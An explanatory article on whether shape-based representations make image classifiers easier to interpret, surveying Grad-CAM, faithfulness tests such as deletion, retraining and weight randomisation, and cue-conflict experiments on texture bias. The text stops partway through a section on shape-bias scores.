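# Do shape-based representations make image classifiers more interpretable?

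## What would it mean for shape to make an image classifier interpretable?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants called weights. A training procedure starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many labelled pictures until the right label usually scores highest. The resulting classifier often works very well, but training doesn't reveal why it chooses a particular label. Interpretability researchers try to find out what in the picture led to the label, and whether the same thing would lead to a wrong label in another picture.

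One argument for using shape in image classifiers is that it should make them easier to inspect, because people can see and describe an outline, a length or a bend but can make little sense of most of the numbers inside a network. Whether that is right depends largely on what it means for a classifier to use shape and for a person to inspect it.

### From pixels to a label

A program reads a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, which gives about 150,000 numbers. An image classifier turns these numbers into a label. The usual benchmark for this task is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures.

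A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes the grid with filters, which are small squares of weights, often 3 × 3. The network slides each filter across the grid. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values are high where the picture locally resembles the filter's pattern. One layer has dozens or hundreds of filters and produces one map for each, and the next layer's filters run over those maps instead of the pixels. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and sometimes shrinks the maps. A single 3 × 3 filter covers nine positions, but a filter ten layers up draws on a large part of the picture because each of its inputs already summarises a neighbourhood.

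ResNets, the best-known family of CNNs, were designed to solve an unexpected problem with deeper networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). It also made more errors on its own training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. They added a shortcut around every few layers. If those layers compute F(x) from an input x, the block outputs F(x) + x, so the layers only have to learn a correction to x. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

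In a ResNet the maps shrink from 112 × 112 cells to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 × 7. The network then averages each of the last maps into one number and gives every class a score, its logit, by a weighted sum of those averages (plus a constant):

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A^k$ is the k-th map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects map k to class c. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the label.

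The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 196 of them for a 224 × 224 picture. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second, learned list for the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the others, near or far. An extra list, the class token, is updated in the same way, and a final layer computes the logits from it. Unlike a CNN, which has neighbourhoods built into every layer, a vision transformer starts with almost no information about which patches are adjacent and has to learn the spatial relations from data. Both designs are current. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a newer CNN, ConvNeXt-Tiny, as its standard architectures.

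Neither design contains a quantity that anyone defined to represent an ear, an outline or a proportion. Either may well represent such features in pieces spread across many maps, but a person would have to investigate to find out.

### Shape and texture

An object's shape is its outline, its parts and their arrangement, excluding colour and surface pattern. Texture is a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur or stripes, that remains even when the object's outline is lost. The two usually occur together. A cat, for example, has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur.

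Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat" on the ordinary photograph of the cat and 81.4% to "Indian elephant" on a close-up of the skin. On the mixture, called a cue-conflict image, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", with a lemur and a black swan, rather than a cat, in second and third place. This single picture illustrates the distinction but proves little about classifiers in general.

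The line between shape and texture is less clear than the example suggests. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a wall of bottles is a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Shape can also be described at different levels. *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* (Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe, 2023) contrasts Euclidean shape, which depends on angles and ratios of lengths, with topology, which ignores both but preserves properties such as the number of holes. A mug with a handle and a doughnut have the same topology despite their very different Euclidean shapes. Saying that a classifier uses shape could mean either kind, or something in between.

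### Three ways to bring shape in

A designer can make the model compute geometric quantities. A classic example is the geometric moment, a sum over all pixels of the brightness $I$, weighted by powers of the position:

$$m_{pq} = \sum_x \sum_y x^p y^q \, I(x,y)$$

With p = q = 0, this sum is the total brightness. Dividing $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ by that total gives the centre of the bright area, and the second-order moments give its orientation. *Improving Shape Awareness and Interpretability in Deep Networks Using Geometric Moments* (Singh, Shukla and Turaga, 2022) builds a deep network around learnable variants of these sums. *Geo-SIC* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) uses a network to compute how a template must bend to match the picture. The hope is that people can see why the model made its decision. If a logit is computed from a length and a roundness, those numbers are the reason for it, so nobody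 has to reconstruct a reason afterwards.

Another approach keeps the architecture and changes the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that outline still predicted the class but texture did not. No single number inside a network trained this way represents outline, but a reader might be able to predict its failures, because a network that relies on shape should handle unfamiliar surfaces and make mistakes on misleading outlines. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, argued for this kind of knowledge. They suggested that researchers propose a property people can judge by eye, build probe images that vary it, and check whether the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. They thought this most valuable where training data are scarce and a practitioner still needs to know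 what the model will do.

One can also leave a trained model unchanged and express only the explanation in shapes. Such an explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes it after training. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide an image into regions, name the shape of each and estimate how much each contributed to the classification, which yields statements such as "mainly a large elongated structure, and a small circle". The main hope is to detect when a model classifies an image for the wrong reason.

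Finding out that a classifier relies on the wrong evidence can be very useful, whether or not the explanation uses shapes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on their test pictures. Heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%. But the heat maps only marked regions, and people had to interpret them as showing hairstyle, and then gender. Prabhakaran and colleagues want explanations to leave less of this interpretation to people, by showing what kind of structure mattered as well as where it was.

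### Legible, plausible, faithful

A feature is legible if a person can recognise and describe it, whether or not the model's output depends on it. An explanation is plausible if it matches the reason a person would expect, and faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's output depended on.

The distinction between the last two comes from natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and they criticise many researchers for conflating the two. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. If a classifier labels an image "cow" because of the green pasture, but the explanation given is "horns and four legs", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of all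 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50 is faithful, but nobody can interpret it. Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar point about the second case and concluded that more faithful visualisations are typically harder to interpret.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because a strange one would at least make the judge suspicious.

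Explanations in terms of shape seem especially likely to convince people even when they are unfaithful to the model. People expect a cat to be identified by its ears and outline, so an explanation that mentions those features will sound right whether or not the classifier used them. Closer inspection of the explanation does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would need no explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself.

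Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that models that their designers call inherently interpretable need the same checking as any post-hoc method. Researchers once called attention weights in language models inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. A network that represents geometry internally needs this checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every readable explanation to lose some information, so they would rather ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs, than require it to be perfect.

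### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

An attribution scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Grad-CAM, an attribution method from Selvaraju and colleagues, often appears in work on shape. Singh and colleagues compare their own maps with its blurry ones, and Wang and Zhang use it to inspect their shape-based model. Grad-CAM works as follows for a class c.

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, along with the logit $y^c$.
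2. For every cell of every map, compute the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$, which is the rate at which the logit would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map. This gives one weight per map, for its importance to the class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero:

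$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Stretch the result to the size of the picture and colour it in.

Suppose there are only two maps. One has the value 4 in a cell over the cat's ear and a weight of 0.5, so the ear scores 2. The other has the value 5 in a cell over the sofa and a weight of −0.3, so the sofa scores −1.5, which step 4 changes to zero. The ear therefore appears brighter than the sofa. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only evidence for the class.

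The formula adds maps cell by cell, so the heat map has as many cells as the layer it comes from. The grid is 14 × 14 for VGG and AlexNet, the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and 7 × 7 for a standard ResNet, where each cell stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth blobs in published ResNet figures are therefore interpolated from 49 numbers. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers are much worse for distinguishing between classes.

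For the last layer of a ResNet, the two formulas imply that each $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c / Z$, and that the cells of the map, before step 4 removes the negative ones, add up to the logit apart from its constant. So the map fully accounts for the network's final step, but not for anything before it. Each cell depends on pixels well outside its own square, and a high value over an ear could come from the ear's outline or from its fur. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that their map easily locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

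Singh and colleagues contrast such blobs with the crisp object shapes in their own maps, which have 32 × 32 cells. A crisp map is easier to read, but its crispness is not evidence that it is more faithful.

### The case for shape

People name objects by shape. In the standard experiment, as Kenderla and colleagues describe it, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object and calls it a "toma". The child then sees three more objects, one with the same shape, one with the same texture and one with the same colour, and has to choose which is also a toma. Children tend to pick the one with the same shape. This habit is sensible because a rigid object keeps its shape, while other surface features may change with the light. According to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects*, the habit appears by about the age of two and grows out of early vocabulary, most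 of which names solid objects in categories with similar shapes. An explanation in terms of shapes would therefore use distinctions its readers have used since they learned to talk. But the habit has limits. *Beyond the Shape of Things*, an article on how infants extend nouns, gives the example of slippers that look like rabbits. According to the article, older children and adults put function before shape when they know the function.

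Some shape measures have a fixed definition, such as the formula for the centre of a bright area, whereas the meaning of a channel in a trained network depends on training and may change if the network is trained again. Singh and colleagues object that shape-aware networks are seldom "rooted in known mathematical definitions of shape", and propose using moments. Their own network gives up part of that fixed meaning for accuracy by learning the functions that replace $x^p y^q$, because the classical invariant moments discriminate poorly between everyday objects. The argument for defined shape measures seems stronger to me in medicine than for everyday photographs. Wang and Zhang point to neurodegenerative disease, where the brain shrinks and the change of shape is itself the sign that a doctor looks for.

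Fixed definitions also allow comparison across images, which is the advantage Prabhakaran and colleagues rely on most. A pixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so heat maps of different photographs remain separate pictures. Because "small circle" means the same thing in every image, one can add up the contributions of small circles over a whole class and reach a general claim that new images could contradict, such as that small circles count in favour of the class. That claim is only as reliable as the link between the label and what the model responded to. A region that a program labels "small circle" also has a colour and a texture, and the model may have responded to those instead.

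## How can an explanation be tested for faithfulness?

A faithful explanation identifies what a model's output depended on, so changing what it identifies should change the output. If a network labelled a photograph "cat" because of the ears, the same photograph with different ears should get a lower "cat" score. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check against, so they test explanations by changing the image, the training data, the model's weights or what a person knows about the model, and comparing the results.

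Researchers designed most of these tests for heat maps, which mark places in an image. That limits what the tests can show about shape, because an object's shape and texture are usually in the same place.

### Deletion and insertion

If a heat map correctly marks the pixels that matter, covering them should quickly lower the probability of the class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two scores that are still in common use, one of which is the deletion score.

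1. Rank the pixels of the image by their value in the heat map.
2. Replace them with a constant value, such as grey, starting with the highest-ranked, and run the model on the altered image after each batch.
3. Plot the probability of the original class against the fraction of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

If $x_q$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$, and $p_c$ is the probability of class c, the score is

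$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_q)\, dq$$

and a low value is good. Suppose an image consists of four equal patches, one of which contains the cat's ears. If the map ranks that patch first, the probability of "cat" might go 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 as the patches disappear, which gives an area of about 0.23. A map that ranks the ears last might produce 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, with an area of 0.75.

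Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve indicates a better explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that didn't depend on human opinion about which parts of an image should matter.

A good score is evidence that the output is sensitive to the marked pixels, but only under one series of alterations, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes. The score also means little without a control. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop-disease photographs, two kinds of heat map scored 0.932 and 0.925 on insertion over 200 test images, while restoring the pixels in random order scored 0.902. Both maps beat the random order, but by at most 0.03, so a reader who saw only the 0.932 would badly overestimate the map's contribution.

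The scores can also be similar for explanations that are obviously different. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same synthetic digit image, one tight and one that includes a large, clearly irrelevant area. The looser mask scored slightly better on insertion (0.986 versus 0.981), and both scored 0.118 on deletion.

Once a score is popular, people optimise for it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes attributions by optimising the two areas directly. Because these maps are optimised for the score, a high score is not independent evidence that they are faithful. The paper also compares its methods on other measures, including the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class.

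### Masked images are unlike training images

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in ImageNet. When the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or just that the image looks strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

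Masks can also mislead a classifier because they have outlines of their own. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored region on a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may label it "balloon", so they blur the canvas for insertion. For deletion they keep the constant fill, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. A model that relies on outlines could be especially prone to mistaking a mask's outline for an object, which would make the test less reliable for the models that shape researchers want to examine. I know of no measurement of this.

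The choice of fill, or baseline, can change which explanation method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the baseline. They also proved that the problem exists for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of pixels. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its brightness, so the best map ranks pixels by that product. If random noise is added to the pixel instead, the average change depends only on $w_i$, and they show that the plain gradient is then optimal. Suppose one pixel has weight 1 and brightness 0.9, and another has weight 2 and brightness 0.2. The first matters more under the zero baseline (0.9 against 0.4), and the second matters more under noise (2 against 1). Both rankings are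 valid, because how much a pixel matters depends on what would have been there instead.

Insertion rankings were more stable in their experiments, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far outside the distribution. The highest-scoring maps were therefore those that most quickly made the image look normal again. Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline that removes information without producing strange images, but none of the existing ones they tested did both. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted some class even when the baseline filled the entire image.

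A study of breast MRI scans shows the effect in a practical setting. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, scored heat maps for a vision transformer that classified scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed intensity: an extreme black, an extreme white, or the lowest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer ignore the patch altogether, which is possible because a transformer processes patches as separate items. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

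| Order of removal | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random removal by 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of it, does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage is 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the protocol. The effect on the ranking itself seems milder, since the same two methods lead in every column and only swap first and second place, with overlapping confidence intervals. The fill method most affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from random removal. The study covers a single task and a model with 57% accuracy.

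Several groups have tried to remove evidence more cleanly. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the gap with realistic content from an image generator, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) does the same for wildlife pictures. However, Picard and colleagues tried a baseline of this type and report that it did not solve the problem. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) leaves the pixels alone and switches off the corresponding activations inside the network. One example compares small sets of pixels that are each sufficient for the label "platypus". The sets found by ordinary masking contain no part of the platypus. The network may recognise a platypus by its surroundings, or the mask itself may have led it to that label, and a masking test cannot distinguish between the two.

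### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heat map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. Because the new network was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the heat maps identified pixels that carried information. They repeated each training run five times and generated 540 modified datasets.

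Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 input features carried any information. They deliberately ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed in that order, making the ranking seem reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

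On real photographs, three standard methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random removal, and often did worse. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which finds edges without a trained model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random removal, but simply averaging the 15 maps did not help.

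Retraining means the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanation. This matters a good deal for shape. Suppose a classifier recognises cats only by fur, and a heat map correctly marks the fur. ROAR removes the fur, and the new network learns to recognise cats by their outline instead. Accuracy barely drops, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up until every redundant feature is gone, and they remove pixels at several levels to find the point where it falls. That can reveal that a dataset has redundant cues, but not which of them the original network used.

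Later work also found a bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper on attribution, ran ROAR on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own, more detailed method. Smoothing the detailed maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. A comparison between a blurry Grad-CAM map and a crisp map of an object's shape would therefore favour Grad-CAM. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction. If a map covers the object exactly, the grey hole has the object's silhouette, and the new network can learn to classify the image from that silhouette.

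### Randomising the model's weights

Another test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat maps at each stage. A map that stays the same when all the weights are random cannot depend on what the network learned.

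Guided backpropagation, which traces only positive signals back from the output to the pixels, produced nearly the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation map to sharpen it. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. The verdict on Grad-CAM depends somewhat on the measure of similarity. By one that compares the structure of two images, its maps changed about as little as those of the two guided methods, which failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values were no longer related to the original signs, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

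In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to more than 95% accuracy on them, which it could achieve only by memorising. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained its arbitrary label.

The maps that failed the test looked much like the output of an edge detector. This is a problem for shape-based explanations, because a map that traces a bird's outline looks like proof that the network used the outline. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, observe that gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges and that people tend to notice them, so researchers got "the answer we wanted to hear" from the maps whether or not it was true.

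Newer methods can still fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a method called SplitLRP, whose maps from before and after randomising the last three layers of a VGG16 network had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats the test as a complementary diagnostic because other researchers have found important shortcomings in randomising from the output backwards. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists several later variants of the test, including one that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the result more stable.

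*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, so passing them proves much less than failing them. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with a model's weights and print the resulting noise. It would pass because it would produce a completely different map for every model, but its maps would explain nothing.

### Shape or texture in the same place

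A heat map could do well on all these tests without showing whether a classifier uses shape. Suppose the training images contain only striped circles (class A) and plain squares (class B). Let s = 1 if the outline is circular and 0 otherwise, and t = 1 if the surface is striped and 0 otherwise. Model S uses only shape and has a logit of 2s − 1 for class A, while model T uses only texture and has a logit of 2t − 1. Each model predicts class A when its logit is positive.

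| Image | s | t | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped circle | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Plain square | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Striped circle, object masked | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain circle | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Striped square | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Both models classify every training image correctly. Masking the object removes the outline and the stripes together, so each model's logit falls from +1 to −1. A heat map that marks the object is correct for both models and gets the same deletion score for both. Retraining doesn't distinguish them either, because if the same grey rectangle covers every object, a new network can do no better than chance, whichever model the map came from.

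On a plain circle the models finally disagree, with +1 from S and −1 from T. Knowing where the evidence lies does not show whether it is shape or texture. To find out, one has to change one property and hold the other fixed:

$$\Delta_{\text{shape}} = y(s{=}1,\, t) - y(s{=}0,\, t)$$

For Model S this difference is 2, whatever the texture, and for Model T it is 0.

A finer mask that covered only the inside of the circle would erase the stripes and leave the outline, so S and T would respond differently. Such a mask would turn the striped circle into a plain one, so it would test a property and not just a location. Removing texture this way is hard to do cleanly in a photograph, because a cat's fur, for example, extends to the cat's outline and partly forms it.

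Testing one changed image may not be enough. A third model, with the logit 2st − 1, needs both cues to give +1. It matches Models S and T on the training images, and on the plain circle it gives −1, like Model T. Someone who tested only the plain circle would wrongly conclude that the third model relies on texture alone. Testing the striped square would reveal the error, because Model T gives +1 there and the third model gives −1.

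Geirhos and colleagues' image of a cat with elephant skin is a photographic version of this test. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) ran a simpler version in *Explanation Alignment*, with colour in place of texture. They added a small coloured square to the corner of each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a different colour for each digit. A network trained on these images scored 99.6% on test images coloured the same way. When the researchers randomised the colours but left the digits unchanged, its accuracy dropped to 46.1%. A second network, trained with random colours, scored 98.1% on both test sets.

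So the first network relied heavily on colour. But with ten digits, a network that used only colour would have scored about 10% once the colours were random. The first network scored higher, which indicates that it had also learned something about the digits. The heat maps were more one-sided, with the most important point inside the coloured square for 93.7% of images and on the digit for only 4.8%.

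Tests of this kind have their own weaknesses. Someone must suspect a property in advance, and a change to a photograph rarely affects only that property. The tests also produce unfamiliar images, as masking does. No training image in the example is a plain circle, and this can't be avoided because the test needs an image with one property but not the other. A researcher can make the edited image as natural as possible otherwise, and check that a similar edit to an irrelevant property does not change the output.

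### Overlap with the object's outline

A different kind of score compares the heat map with a region that a person has marked, such as a bounding box or the object's silhouette. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the region. Intersection over union divides the area that the map and the region share by the total area they cover, and ranges from 0 to 1.

Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi (2023), in *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, used such a score to find which of five networks is "most faithful in using object shapes". They traced the objects in 307 photographs by hand and measured how well Grad-CAM maps matched the silhouettes, with adjustable penalties for missing part of the object and spilling into the background. MobileNet, a small CNN, had the best scores in two of the three settings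 (0.51 and 0.46), and a vision transformer scored lowest in two of them.

These numbers measure plausibility, which is whether the map agrees with what a person expects. They don't show which network uses shape, because a silhouette contains the object's texture as well as its outline, so correct maps of Model T and Model S would match the striped circle equally well. They don't measure faithfulness either, since nobody changes anything and looks at the output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars by the road. A map that correctly marks the road gets a lower overlap score than one that wrongly marks the car. The MRI study also suggests that plausible maps can differ in faithfulness. In an example with a malignant lesion, all the methods that explain a particular class highlighted the lesion, yet across the test set their deletion scores under attention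 masking ranged from 0.336 to 0.447.

Despite this criticism, the agreement still reveals something about the model if the maps are reasonably accurate. Bang and colleagues use overlap to look for models that rely on the wrong evidence. In their digit experiment, the highest point of the map fell on the digit for 69.9% of images with the sound network and 4.8% with the colour-dependent one. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on the ordinary test images, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the difference. The overlap score also didn't require anyone to guess beforehand that colour was the problem, as a property change would have.

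Measuring the overlap between an explanation map and the object is a sensible way to screen for reliance on the background. A low score can suggest that the classifier is using the background, and changing the suspected background can then confirm the problem. A high score is much less informative, because it doesn't show whether the classifier used an animal's fur or its outline, and any fault in the map also affects the score.

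### Predicting the model

All of this leaves out the person for whom the explanation is meant. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's output on seven new images without any heat map, and repeated the cycle twice more. Hiding the maps during the test matters, because a map could otherwise give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works. After K training images, the score is

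$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

and the overall score combines the three rounds. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. One control group saw maps of what is visually striking in the image, computed without the model, in case any colourful overlay made people pay more attention.

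The study recruited 1,150 participants and used three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. Grad-CAM scored 1.34. By the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84.1% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% without explanations. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by overall shape, and the best methods scored 1.13. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. No method helped significantly on this task, and Grad-CAM scored 0.90.

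Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions matter but not which features within them. A map that highlights the ears, for example, doesn't show whether the network responds to pointed ears or to a narrow base. Colin and colleagues support this explanation with the finding that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation over three tasks that differ in many other ways, so I'd treat the explanation as a promising hypothesis, though it is also one of the better arguments for describing shape explicitly.

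They found no sign that better deletion scores made explanations more useful, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. But deletion scores depend heavily on the baseline, so this is weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to users. A cleaner test controls the explanation's correctness directly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with a simulated time-series classifier whose rule the researchers set themselves. Different groups of participants learned from heat maps that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

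A language model would be cheaper to use than human participants, but it can work out the answer without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) documents this risk for explanations of language models. The paper also distinguishes forward simulation, which means predicting the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, which means predicting how the output changes when someone alters the input.

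The difference matters for shape. If the test contains only striped circles and plain squares, a person who believes that Model T looks for circles will predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the model. The test has to include a plain circle to reveal the mistake. A heat map of the striped circle would not help that person predict the output for a plain circle, whereas the explanation "a circular outline" leads to a definite prediction of +1, which would be wrong.

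## Do ordinary image classifiers already rely on shape?

People who argue for adding shape to image classifiers often claim that ordinary networks ignore it. If so, a shape-based model uses different evidence, which people find easier to check. If ordinary networks already use shape, adding more may change little, and the harder problem is finding out how they use it.

Standard convolutional networks mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape. In one experiment, a network labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant", which did much to popularise the claim that classifiers rely on texture rather than shape. Such experiments don't show which cue networks need more for ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, and researchers still dispute this. A network that needs shape may also need only small pieces of it, such as an ear, and tests have found that standard convolutional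 networks make little use of the whole arrangement of parts.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side. The researchers kept only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so any network that failed on a mixture had correctly classified both of its source images.

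They combined the two sets by style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe images in two ways. The feature maps of a deep layer record which patterns occur where. To describe texture, the procedure multiplies pairs of maps cell by cell and sums over all positions:

$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k A_{ij}^l$$

This sum is large if patterns k and l tend to occur together, wherever that happens, so it describes the patterns but not their layout. Style transfer then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its deep feature maps resemble those of the object photograph and its sums resemble those of the texture image. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images this way. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category.

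Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But these images, like the masked ones in deletion tests, are unlike any training photograph, so the missing texture may not be the cause. Cue-conflict images are closer to training photographs because they have the colours and fine detail of a natural picture.

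### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The percentages above are shape-bias scores:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

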